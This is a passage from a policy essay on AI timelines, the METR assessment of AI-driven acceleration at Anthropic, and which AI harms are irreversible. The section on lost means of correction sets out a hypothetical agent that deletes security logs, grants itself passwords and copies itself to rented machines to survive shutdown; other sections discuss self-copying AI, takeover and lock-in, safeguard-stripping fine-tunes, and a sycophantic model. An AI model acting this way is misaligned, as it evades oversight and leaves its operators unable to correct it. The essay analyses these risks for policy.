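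It is unclear how much a government can rely on such arguments. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, point out that a well-known argument from future generations would justify reducing existential risk even if it required extreme sacrifices from people alive today, and conclude that democratic governments cannot use it to guide policy. They think ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes, as Jones also found.

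### The view in politics and industry

President Trump's objection to delay concerns rivals more than patients. He has said that "whoever wins AI wins", which implies that slowing down means losing. Malay Mail's *Google’s AI boss calls for urgent research into threats* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation to the AI summit in Delhi in February 2026, said the administration firmly opposed global AI governance.

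In the terms of Jones's model, a country that stops alone gives up the growth but keeps most of the risk. An agreement that binds everyone would avoid this problem. Who builds AI first matters a great deal if the main fear is that an authoritarian government will use it to dominate others, but winning the race doesn't protect anyone from a system that nobody can control.

Even people who agree that America must stay ahead disagree about restricting chip sales to China. Amodei wants tighter limits on sales of advanced chips. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes those chips, called the American export controls a failure in May 2025 and said they had spurred Chinese companies to develop their own. Huang has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but it may still be correct.

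Demis Hassabis, the co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, objects to regulating AI too soon. In an October 2026 profile in the *Wall Street Journal*, he said that "wrong regulation is worse than no regulation" (reported in Free Press Journal, 2026). According to a fuller account in Chinese, *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (程, 2026), he believes that rules for something people do not yet fully understand will almost certainly be wrong. He also thinks that curing serious diseases would do most to win public acceptance of AI.

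Hassabis is nonetheless concerned about the dangers. The same month, he told a summit in Dublin that recent break-ins by AI agents were "early warning shots" and that major incidents could follow within a couple of years, according to Indian Express' *Google Deepmind’s Hassabis calls AI hacks ‘early warning shots’* (2026). In July he had proposed an American standards body that would see new models 30 days before launch and could coordinate a slowdown if it found major risks, according to Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI government oversight*. The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says "nobody in the world knows what happens next"* reported that the body's evaluations would be voluntary at first and mandatory later.

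These positions are consistent if he objects to detailed laws that are hard to change and wants a flexible body that can revise its tests. But a mandatory evaluation is still regulation, and somebody has to write the first version before the technology is fully understood. Waiting to understand it better is also risky for someone who expects AGI within two to three years. At the Dublin summit, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said more directly that parts of the industry had an "allergy" to regulation and needed to get over it.

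### Do the benefits need the most dangerous systems?

Many of the benefits may require much less than superintelligence. Biologists already use the protein program AlphaFold, and few people fear that it will escape human control. A pause in building the most capable general models could exempt such tools. Narayanan and Kapoor's account of slow adoption also suggests that hospitals could keep benefiting from existing models for years during such a pause.

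Bostrom doubts that systems just short of AGI would lower death rates quickly, since new treatments must pass long clinical trials and then reach people around the world. But he accepts that a medical breakthrough without AGI would change his conclusion. He writes that if people became confident that age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years for AGI, because most people would still be alive to benefit.

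The strength of this objection depends on the benefit. Specialised tools might be enough to find a drug for one kind of cancer, but extending life to 1,400 years, if it is possible at all, would probably take far more capable AI. The benefits that justify the greatest risks are therefore also the most speculative. Someone who counts only the modest benefits needs superintelligence less and, on Bostrom's own figures, should accept much less risk to get it.

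Critics of haste also point out that delay postpones most benefits without destroying them. This is largely true of growth, which extinction would end permanently. If growth of 10% a year started a year late, and incomes rose by 2% in the meantime, people would reach any given standard of living about ten months later.

People who die during a delay permanently lose the benefit of any cure that comes later. This is why the humanitarian argument is stronger than the economic one. A pause that became permanent would deny the benefits to everyone else too, which is a reason to decide in advance how a pause would end.

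### Who agreed to the operation?

A heart patient who chooses surgery risks only their own life, but a company that launched a superintelligent system would be choosing for everyone, including people who would have refused. In *full speed ahead*, Häggström finds Bostrom's support for rushing abhorrent in present circumstances. Häggström is 58 and writes about his own chances of reaching 65 before AI kills him.

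Supporters of speed can reply that nobody asked the sick whether they agreed to a delay either. Bostrom accepts that no single date suits everyone. He argues that people who are old, ill or poor generally have less to lose and less time to wait, so they should prefer an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable. Giving extra weight to the worst off would therefore bring the date forward. Jones reaches a similar conclusion about poverty, since extra consumption does more for people who have little. But these are claims about people's interests, and neither model includes a survey of what the sick and the poor want.

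The reply also doesn't support leaving the decision to developers. In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, Binder (2021) found that humanity could rationally accept a risk of a few per cent, but that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even more. Bostrom notes that the people who build the system may also receive a disproportionate share of the profits and glory. Even if he is right that moderate risks are worth taking, a company acting in its own interest would probably launch too early.

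## How soon developers and others expect far more capable systems

Knowing roughly when the dangerous systems will arrive would make it easier to plan both Bostrom's short pause and the 18-month safeguard. Estimates currently range from 2027 to the mid-2030s, partly because forecasters disagree and partly because they are predicting different events.

### What the developers predict

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had met a goal set the previous autumn, to build an automated "research intern". According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), the system does well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. OpenAI's next goal is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*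 quotes the company describing this researcher as a model that can "further progress on deep learning and alignment".

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind uses a broader milestone, AGI. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* reports that he means human-level cognition across the full range of cognitive abilities. It also cites Dario Amodei's forecast at Davos in January 2025 that AI would be "better than almost all humans at almost all tasks" within two to three years. Amodei's company, Anthropic, also has a threshold for AI that doubles the speed of its research.

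| Developer | Date of statement | Milestone | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | September 2026 | Research intern that works under human direction | Already reached, by OpenAI's account |
| OpenAI | September 2026 | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 |
| Google DeepMind (Hassabis) | October 2026 | AGI with all human cognitive abilities | Late 2028 to late 2029 |
| Anthropic (Amodei) | January 2025 | AI better than almost all humans at almost all tasks | 2027, or January 2028 at the latest |
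| Anthropic | November 2026 | Two years of research progress in one | Already reached, by Anthropic's account |

Anthropic's threshold is the easiest of these to reach, because human researchers could double their speed with very good AI assistants, without AI doing anything alone. OpenAI's automated researcher has to do more of the work itself, but only in one field. Hassabis asks for much more than either. He has proposed an "Einstein Test", in which developers would train a system only on what people knew up to 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

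So OpenAI could build its automated researcher on time without anyone having AGI in Hassabis's sense. But AGI might follow soon after if the automated researcher set off recursive self-improvement. Most forecasts of superintelligence within a few years depend on such self-improvement.

Hassabis has shortened his forecast, but sources give different figures for his earlier estimates. In December 2025 he told Axios that AGI could be five to ten years away, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, quotes him giving the same range at Davos in January 2026 and "2030 plus or minus a year" at Stanford a few months later. The *Wall Street Journal* profile that carried his October forecast put his previous estimate at three to five years. In a podcast covered in The Decoder's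 *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions*, he said there was a very good chance of AGI within five years and that DeepMind was "pretty much on track" with a 20-year prediction its co-founder Shane Legg made in 2010.

Between December and October, the middle of his range moved from mid-2033 to spring 2029. Some of that may be a change of emphasis, since most of what he said before October was already close to 2030. According to Tom's Guide, he has also acknowledged using urgent language partly to make governments and economists pay attention. His reasons are more informative than his numbers. He is encouraged by AI agents that carry out multi-step tasks, but this spring he still listed continuous learning, memory and consistent reasoning as unsolved problems.

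### Measuring the trend

METR, the nonprofit that reviewed Anthropic's risk report, also produces the best-known chart of AI progress. It shows each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes at a given success rate, usually 50% or 80%. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, the time horizon was about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 (the model behind the original ChatGPT), 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025), and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026).

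METR used to estimate that horizons doubled every seven months, or a little more than tripled each year. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on an update from early 2026, puts the newer pace at about tenfold a year. The essay predicts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. Companies had been spending a growing share of their computing power on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and they can't keep increasing that share once it is large.

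Another measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that the research group Epoch AI calculates from the results of many tests. According to Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, about five points on this index correspond to a doubling of the 80% time horizon among the models METR has tested. Epoch estimates that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024. At that rate, the horizon doubles roughly every four months. If a company's score rose twice as fast, its horizon would double every two months, so a seemingly modest change in the index's slope implies a large change in what models can do a year later.

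Epoch AI has tested whether AI progress is accelerating by fitting several curves to past results and comparing how well each predicts data left out of the fitting. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of its four measures. Epoch links this to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

No single measure captures all progress. OpenAI has published figures on how well its models predict unfamiliar text after the first stage of training, before developers teach them to reason or act as assistants. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little on this measure, although they were released almost three years apart. Over the same period, the time horizon rose from 4 minutes to about 6 hours, a gain that the first-stage figures reflect almost none of. Since GPT-5.3, first-stage results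 have been improving again too.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In its assessment of 5 November 2026, METR tried to find out whether AI was already speeding up AI research. Its staff worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). They saw test scores for unreleased models, training and computing data, headcounts and staff surveys, and held about 15 interviews. Anthropic refused a few requests.

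The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Drawing also on the redacted evidence, METR estimates an overall speed-up of about two times, but would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

People outside the AI companies cannot see much of the acceleration. METR's data included three models that Anthropic had finished training between July and October but had not released. An earlier estimate of 1.7, which Anthropic published with its Haiku 5.5 model, did not include all of them. Mowshowitz concedes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that there was a single jump, at the model called Mythos, and no lasting change in the rate.

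#### Where the 80% comes from

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it, as Rodriguez explains, but they do not account for how long it has lasted. It began around the time Claude became able to write code by itself for hours. METR guesses that AI now accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, a figure that Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) also reported. If Anthropic makes two years of progress in one, AI would be responsible for almost ten months of the extra year. METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

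Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures in informal polls. Users of its most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice what staff had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence. People gave them quickly, and even an accurate figure for one person would not apply to the company. As a hypothetical example, if AI made half of a researcher's work 12 times faster and did nothing for the other half, a 24-day job would take 13 days, one for the first half and 12 for the second. The researcher would finish less than twice as fast.

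The same arithmetic suggests why some people expect AI research to hit a bottleneck. As AI takes over the easy tasks, the remaining ones take up a growing share of the time. METR looked for limits from algorithms, computing power and data, and found no evidence that any of these would stop progress in the next 12 months. METR isn't confident about this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more.

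METR found that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research mainly by assisting people. AI could not yet do major work on the core of model training entirely by itself, according to KSL, although Anthropic's researchers saw early signs that it soon might. This is still some distance from AI developing new models without people.

A compounding speed-up shortens timelines much more than a one-time one. If Anthropic stays at twice its old rate, it will make ten years' worth of progress in five years. If its speed instead doubles every year, it will make two years' worth in the first year, four in the second and the remaining four in the first half of the third, for a total of two and a half years. METR says it cannot rule out much faster progress within six months, but a speed-up of 1.9 times is consistent with either path.

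#### Is it really twice as fast?

Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, so the public has to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal", in METR's words. Outside critics have concentrated on the material they can see.

The philosopher Toby Ord argues that Mythos came from a much larger training run, and that such runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. Once he allows for that jump, the scores show progress only about 1.4 times as fast. Rodriguez, who reports this objection, considers it a fair reading of the scores. But she also reports that Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that the scores were the main reason METR could publish for its conclusion, not its main reason overall. METR tried different statistical methods, sets of tests and selections of models, and nearly every version showed progress about twice as fast.

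Anthropic's speed-up also looks smaller when its models are compared with other companies' models than with its own earlier ones. It may have been catching up with its rivals, in which case part of the acceleration should fade now that it has caught up. METR accepts that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look fast by comparison. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, though their analysis does not establish how much is due to AI.

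OpenAI's figures are a useful comparison because its researchers use AI heavily too. On its internal version of the index, its models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch's 14 for the whole industry since late 2024, according to the Russian site iXBT in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). OpenAI's rate is only about 17% higher. The two periods overlap, so the comparison probably understates any recent change, but Mother Jones also describes the increase as small. If using AI for research reliably doubled the speed of progress, OpenAI's increase would probably be larger.

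There is good evidence that Anthropic has sped up, and reasonably good evidence that AI is one of the causes. The 80% estimate is a guess that nobody can check, though the people who made it saw more than anyone else outside the company.

#### Anthropic's answer

McCandlish had said that Anthropic's own report would follow "in the coming weeks". The company gave part of its answer in the documents for its share sale. On 2 November it warned investors that it might be approaching its threshold for dramatic acceleration. In the version of 10 November, five days after METR's assessment, it treated the threshold as already met, according to Playtech.ro's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*. It based this on the current pace and on what it expects from its next models.

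Anthropic has effectively accepted the conclusion it rejected in August, when it publicly put the speed-up at "less than a factor of 2". Rodriguez reports that METR got 1.97 when it ran Anthropic's private numbers. The August statement was therefore accurate, but readers could learn very little from it about how close Anthropic was to a factor of 2. Anthropic said it was evaluating what the crossing implies, but did not say what it would do.

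### What the index leaves out

The Anthropic index covers tasks that a computer or an answer key can grade, such as a programming problem with a known solution. Much of research instead depends on decisions that nobody can grade until much later, if at all, such as which idea deserves a month of expensive computing time. People in the field call the ability to make these decisions well "research taste."

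OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, an update from November 2026, reports that the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models. Staff who worked on GPT-6 Astra and its successor still credited people with most of the key ideas.

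Naam draws a strongly sceptical conclusion from such data. He calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on real research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on benchmark scores are 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. He also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend or the AI 2027 scenario implies.

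His comparison is the best evidence for a slower forecast, but it depends heavily on the 80% standard. The same OpenAI agents succeed almost half the time on tasks of two to four hours, so at a 50% standard their horizon is probably around two hours instead of 16 minutes. Which standard matters depends on how bad a failure would be. A 50% success rate may be enough for a researcher who can run ten attempts overnight and keep the one that works, but it is too low for running a payroll. Staff may also give agents harder work as the agents improve, which would hold down the measured success rate.

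The index can also understate the acceleration. AI's scores on mathematics tests are not rising much faster than before, although AI has begun to settle problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. METR lists this kind of mismatch among the reasons its estimate may be too low. The index also doesn't measure how quickly hospitals or banks adopt new models, which is the subject of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument.

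### The forecasts that moved

The AI Futures Project, which wrote AI 2027, has revised its dates repeatedly since that scenario appeared.

| Published | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superintelligence | Early 2028 |
| December 2025 | Full automation of coding | 3 to 5 years later than in its previous model |
| Spring 2026 | Full automation of coding | Mid-2028, moved from late 2029 (Kokotajlo's median) |
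| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |
| November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% chance before 2028 |

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* summarised the original scenario, in which coding agents substantially speed up AI research in 2027, pass the human level in the middle of that year and lead to superintelligence by early 2028. The AI Futures Project lengthened its forecast in *AI Futures Model* (2025), in significant part because it expected AI to help less with research before coding was fully automated.

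The AI Futures Project's next revision, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), shortened the forecast again. It defined full automation of coding as the point when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, moved his median for reaching that point (the date by which he thinks it is as likely as not to happen) more than a year earlier.

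METR's assessment then contradicted the assumption behind the longer forecast. If METR is right, AI was already helping a great deal while people still did the most important work, and the acceleration came five months earlier than in AI 2027. Kokotajlo had put the chance of the recent trends at about 4%. Mowshowitz reports that Kokotajlo's colleague Eli Lifland moved his median forecast for a superhuman AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027. All of the group's forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

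The group changed direction twice in a year, reasonably, because new evidence arrived about the key assumption it had already identified. But the revisions also show how sensitive such models are, since a different estimate of one quantity moved the result by years.

Ryan Greenblatt, another safety researcher, also changed his forecast. He had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, but now says he was seriously wrong and that the assessment made him think superintelligence within one to two years is much more likely. Shlegeris gives about a one in three chance that companies build superintelligence within the next year. Mowshowitz is more cautious, giving a somewhat under 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. He worries that people are treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline when it is only a possibility. He also thinks they should have changed their minds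 months earlier, because the companies had been reporting the same thing.

These revisions are not independent. The people who made them mostly know each other's work and responded to the same document, whose most important evidence they could not read. If five forecasters shorten their timelines in response to one assessment, their revisions add little evidence beyond the assessment itself.

### The slower forecasts

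Marcus wrote in spring 2026 that AGI would not arrive this decade. He agreed with the reasons Hassabis had given at Davos, that current systems were nowhere near the highest human creativity and that robots were still far behind human bodies. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, said in 2024 that human-level AI was about a decade away. As of August, forecasters on Metaculus, a website open to the public, expected "weakly general AI" in 2028, but that is a less demanding milestone than human-level AI.

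All three forecasts were made before METR's assessment and so don't account for it, but that doesn't refute them. Marcus thinks current methods lack certain abilities, and a faster rise in scores on gradable tasks would not mean that systems had gained them. Faster AI research without those abilities would be a bigger problem for his view, because a system could then help build a successor that had them.

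Naam, who wrote after the assessment and took it into account, doesn't deny that AI is improving rapidly. He argues that forecasters have extrapolated from tidy tests to messy work, and that they should use the data companies now publish on that work. He criticises Anthropic in particular for disclosing less than OpenAI.

### Should anyone believe the developers?

Developers see models months before anyone else does. At the launch of GPT-5.5, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called recent progress "surprisingly slow" and predicted "extremely significant improvements in the medium term", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been "surprisingly slow"*. OpenAI's later figures on the first stage of training show a large gain. METR's staff had not expected a substantial acceleration at Anthropic until they saw the internal data, so the developer did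 have information that outsiders lacked.

Commercial interest can distort forecasts in either direction. A company about to sell shares gains if investors believe its technology will soon transform the economy. But Anthropic also had reasons to report less acceleration, because crossing its threshold brings expensive security obligations and awkward questions. METR found that the public August report understated the acceleration. In May, METR (2026) had concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the staff survey was small and its questions were too coarse.

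Developers have a poor record of predicting dates. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had judged five well-known predictions by August and found four wrong. Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code by 2025. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, expected AI agents to join the workforce in 2025, and Elon Musk, xAI's founder, expected AI smarter than any human by the end of that year. Geoffrey Hinton, then at Google, said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. The number of radiologists in the United States rose by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023. The correct prediction was Yudkowsky's bet that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

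Five predictions are too few to support a percentage, and the site selects the most prominent ones. Its verdicts, which AI models help to check, also depend on how it words the test. It judged Hinton by how many radiologists had jobs, although his claim was about whether AI would read scans better than they did. A prediction can also be judged wrong when it is only months early. Amodei's failed for 2025, but Narayanan's note of September 2026 suggests that it had largely come true at many companies by then, without making programmers unnecessary. The economic upheaval that many people would have inferred from his forecast did not follow.

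OpenAI's research intern counts as a success so far, because the company set a target date a year ahead and says it met that date. But OpenAI wrote the definition and judged the result. Kokotajlo, who once worked at OpenAI, has a better forecasting record than most. Astral Codex Ten, whose author helped write AI 2027, reviewed Kokotajlo's 2021 essay describing the years up to 2026. Kokotajlo got the broad course right well before ChatGPT existed. He expected American chip export controls and AI beating people at the board game Diplomacy to come later than they did, and he predicted a rise in AI propaganda that did not happen.

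Developers' predictions about what their next model will be able to do therefore deserve more trust than their predictions about how it will affect society. Their forecasts of when AGI will arrive depend on both, and also on predictions about research that nobody has done yet.

### What the date changes

If work began in December 2026 on a safeguard that takes 18 months to develop, it would finish in June 2028. That is after the AI Futures Project expects a superhuman researcher and three months after OpenAI's target, but a few months before the start of Hassabis's range and about six years before LeCun's date.

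On the shortest of these timelines, any measure that takes more than a year is likely to be late unless somebody slows development. Priority would go to work that companies can finish in months, such as protecting model weights from theft, monitoring the agents they use internally and giving outside evaluators access. The case for a slowdown would also be stronger, because it may be the only way to gain time for longer work. With ten years or more, governments could train inspectors, negotiate treaties and replace old hospital software. Rules written around today's models would probably be obsolete before they were needed, and an early halt would give up years of benefits to guard against systems still far away.

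A long timeline is no reason to drop the measures that take little effort, because some of the dangers don't depend on AGI. AI agents broke into companies in 2026, when AGI was still years away by Hassabis's definition. Weak safeguards also don't become worth having just because the timeline is short. Mowshowitz argues that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it has no fallback in case the crucial events take longer.

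Both camps would benefit from better data on how much AI is speeding up AI research. OpenAI wants the law to require developers to track and publish such indicators. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes reporting how much of the company's research AI performs, how well people oversee its AI agents and how it divides its computing power. A government could require these figures now without deciding whose forecast to believe, and inspectors could check them more easily than a predicted date for AGI.

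## What makes some harms irreversible

A harm is irreversible if no feasible action could undo it soon enough to matter and without unacceptable sacrifice. A wrong forecast about AI does little lasting harm if people can repair the damage afterwards. Whether they can depends on what they would have to restore, who could restore it, how fast they would have to act and what they would have to sacrifice.

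Suppose a cyberattack cuts off a city's electricity and its hospitals have four days of fuel for emergency power. If engineers restore the supply in three days, the city faces disruption and a large bill. If the attack destroyed equipment and repairs take ten days, the fuel runs out and patients die before the power returns. The damage to the grid is reversible in both cases, but the deaths are not, even if the city compensates the families.

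Many harms can be only partly repaired. The 2017 WannaCry cyberattack on Britain's National Health Service cost £92 million, according to *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025), but hospitals got their computers working again. The European Union's code of practice allows for degrees of reversibility. One feature it uses to identify systemic risks is that a harm is "difficult or impossible to reverse", according to *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025). OpenAI sets a stricter standard with the word "irremediable".

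Whether a harm is irreversible also depends on whose loss is being judged. The Black Death killed a third of Europe, and the 1918 flu killed 50 to 100 million people worldwide. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) classes such events as catastrophic but not existential, because societies eventually recovered. Much of Europe needed more than a century to regain its population after the Black Death, so even the survivors' grandchildren lived in a damaged society. A government that calls a harm reversible should therefore say for whom, and how long recovery would take.

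### Death and extinction

When a person dies, the brain decays, and no known technique can restore the memories and character it held. After extinction there are also no more births, and nobody is left to rebuild or learn from what went wrong. Grey and Segerie conclude that only prevention can work against existential risks.

Extinction would be permanent, but a disaster might not kill everyone. An epidemic that killed 99% of humanity would be the worst event in history, but about 80 million people, roughly the population of Germany, would survive. They would still have books, tools and farmland. Grey and Segerie cite researchers who argue that a collapse from which civilisation never recovers is possible but extremely unlikely.

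This is reassuring about epidemics, which spread more slowly as people become scarce and isolated, but less so about a hostile AI system, which could keep looking for survivors. The estimate of 80 million also assumes that the survivors could find food and one another.

### Copies that nobody can recall

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, use two OpenAI models to show why they consider releasing a model's weights irreversible. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. Outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version, which it could do because the model ran on computers it controlled. That August it published the weights of another model, gpt-oss-120b, which people were later downloading from Hugging Face more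 than 3 million times a month. If somebody found a similar fault in that model, OpenAI could publish a corrected version but could not withdraw the old one.

After a developer publishes a model's weights, strangers save them on their own machines. One of them removes the safeguards by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on new examples. That person then shares the altered version, so others can use it without knowing how to make it. The developer cannot see any of this. Websites can stop hosting the file, which makes it harder to find, but they cannot delete private copies.

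According to Casper and colleagues, there are already thousands of open text models fine-tuned to disable safeguards, and altered image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Stealing a model could have the same result as publishing it, since a thief can also make copies.

Dangerous knowledge spreads in a similar way, though it can be easier to lose than a file. Written instructions may outlast the people with the practical skill to follow them. AI could weaken this protection by supplying some of the missing skill. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on the company's questions about practical know-how and troubleshooting in biology. These questions are only a proxy for laboratory skill.

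#### Does a permanent copy mean permanent harm?

A copy of an open model can last forever without doing much damage. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) agree that a company can open a closed model but cannot close an open one. But they point out that running and altering the largest models takes a lot of computing power and expertise, so for now the danger comes mostly from well-resourced groups. Defenders can also run open models on their own computers to look for weaknesses. One of the two organisations behind the framework, the Chinese company Z.AI, releases open models and so has an interest in how their risks are judged, though outsiders can easily check what it costs to run large models.

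That cost will probably fall, so it may only delay wider misuse. Resilience is a better reason for doubt, because a copied model that can find flaws in today's software becomes less useful to criminals once companies have fixed those flaws. This works less well for biology, because nobody can patch the human body the way companies patch software.

Some people would judge each model release by its marginal risk, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains as the risk it adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. If an equally capable model is already free to download, a second one adds little risk. This test is sensible for a single decision but can mislead over a series. Ten releases could each add a small risk and together raise the total to a level that society would have refused at the start.

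Developers can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model before release by filtering its training data. In one experiment described by Casper and colleagues, filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training and greatly reduced the model's knowledge of dangerous biology, but it also removed many harmless documents. OpenAI researchers found a version of the method ineffective for gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues also suggest releasing models in stages, starting with limited access, so that developers can find problems while they can still change their plans.

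### Processes that keep themselves going

A person who starts an epidemic cannot stop it by changing their mind, because the people already infected go on to infect others. Suppose that each case leads to two new ones. Starting from one case, the tenth round brings 1,024 new cases. If people then keep apart so that each case leads to only half a new one on average, the next round brings 512 cases, the one after that 256, and the outbreak dies out after about a thousand more infections. Had they started keeping apart one round later, about twice as many people would have been infected in total.

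The arithmetic also shows why an epidemic need not be permanent. An epidemic shrinks whenever each case leads, on average, to fewer than one new case, because people have either become immune or changed their behaviour. Smallpox is the best evidence against permanence. It killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century alone, but vaccination had eradicated it by 1980. Eradication still took almost two centuries from the first vaccine, and it helped that smallpox has no animal host. Descendants of the 1918 flu virus still circulate, although the pandemic ended within a few years.

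The deaths are permanent, but the process that causes them usually isn't. The same distinction applies to software that spreads by itself, such as a computer worm. Engineers can repair vulnerable machines and cut off infected ones, but they cannot make stolen medical records secret again.

An AI system that could copy itself and pay for its own computers would be harder to remove than an ordinary worm, because it could change its methods when defenders responded. It would still need electricity, money and computers. If defenders could cut these off faster than it found replacements, it would die out like the epidemic in the example.

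### When the means of correction are lost

People normally correct a faulty AI system by retraining it, limiting its access or switching it off. These corrections depend on staff having accurate records to notice the fault, authority over the computers to stop the system, and confidence that no other copy is running.

Suppose a company lets an AI agent manage its computer network, including the security logs and the backups. The agent has a goal that its developers did not intend, and it could not achieve that goal if it were switched off. It deletes the log entries that would reveal what it is doing, gives itself new passwords and starts a copy on rented machines. When the staff become suspicious and switch off the original, the copy continues. An ordinary software failure leaves the tools for fixing it intact, but this agent has removed the records that staff would need to trace its actions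 and made switching off the original ineffective.

In the break-ins of 2026, people could still stop the agents, and the companies recovered from those failures of control. Nobody has observed a full and lasting loss of control. To be permanent, such a loss would have to survive every later attempt at correction, including attempts by governments that could cut off electricity to whole data centres. A system that depended on people to run power stations and make chips would have a serious weakness. If robots took over that work, there would be much less reason to doubt that a loss of control could be permanent.

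Bales argues in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* that anyone who predicts human disempowerment must show both that AI systems might seize vast power and that this would disempower people. Systems that gained enormous power might still leave people with some, for example by continuing to accept instructions or by leaving most of human life alone. But people would then have control only because the systems allowed it, and they would have no way to get it back if the systems took it away.

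### Lock-in of power or values

Political orders have always ended or changed, partly because they depend on people. Rulers die, their successors want something else, officials stop obeying and rivals invade. In December 1989 the Romanian army changed sides during an uprising, and the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu fled the same day.

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), argue that AGI could remove these sources of change. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

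1. **Preserving the goals.** Computers can store an AI system's goals exactly, keep copies in distant places, and repair any copy that no longer matches the others.
2. **Interpreting them.** When a new situation arises, the institution can restart an unchanged copy of the original system and consult it, so that the meaning of the goals doesn't drift.
3. **Enforcing them.** AI systems with the same goals do the work of officials, police and soldiers. They do not grow old, and they have no reason to change sides.
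4. **Defending the order.** If the institution starts with most of the world's economic and military power, no rival is strong enough to overthrow it.

They conclude that such an institution could pursue its goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

Preserving the goals is the most secure part, because engineers already protect data by storing several copies. Suppose each stored copy of a number has a 1% chance of being corrupted in a given year, independently of the others. With three copies, a computer can use the value that most copies share, which is wrong only if at least two copies fail. The chance of that is about 3 × 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.03%. With five copies, it falls to about 0.001%. The computer can also repair the bad copies every year, before the errors add up.

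Interpretation and enforcement require much more, because developers would have to know how to give AGI a goal and ensure that it keeps it, which nobody can yet do reliably. Safety research that makes AI more obedient would reduce the risk of losing control of it, but would also make it easier for a small group to lock in its own rule.

Defending a lock-in requires one institution, or a coalition, to gain overwhelming power and keep it long enough to build the system. If several countries had comparable AI, each could threaten the others' arrangements. The founders might also disagree, or deliberately leave later generations free to change the rules. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that lock-in is feasible but do not claim that it will happen.

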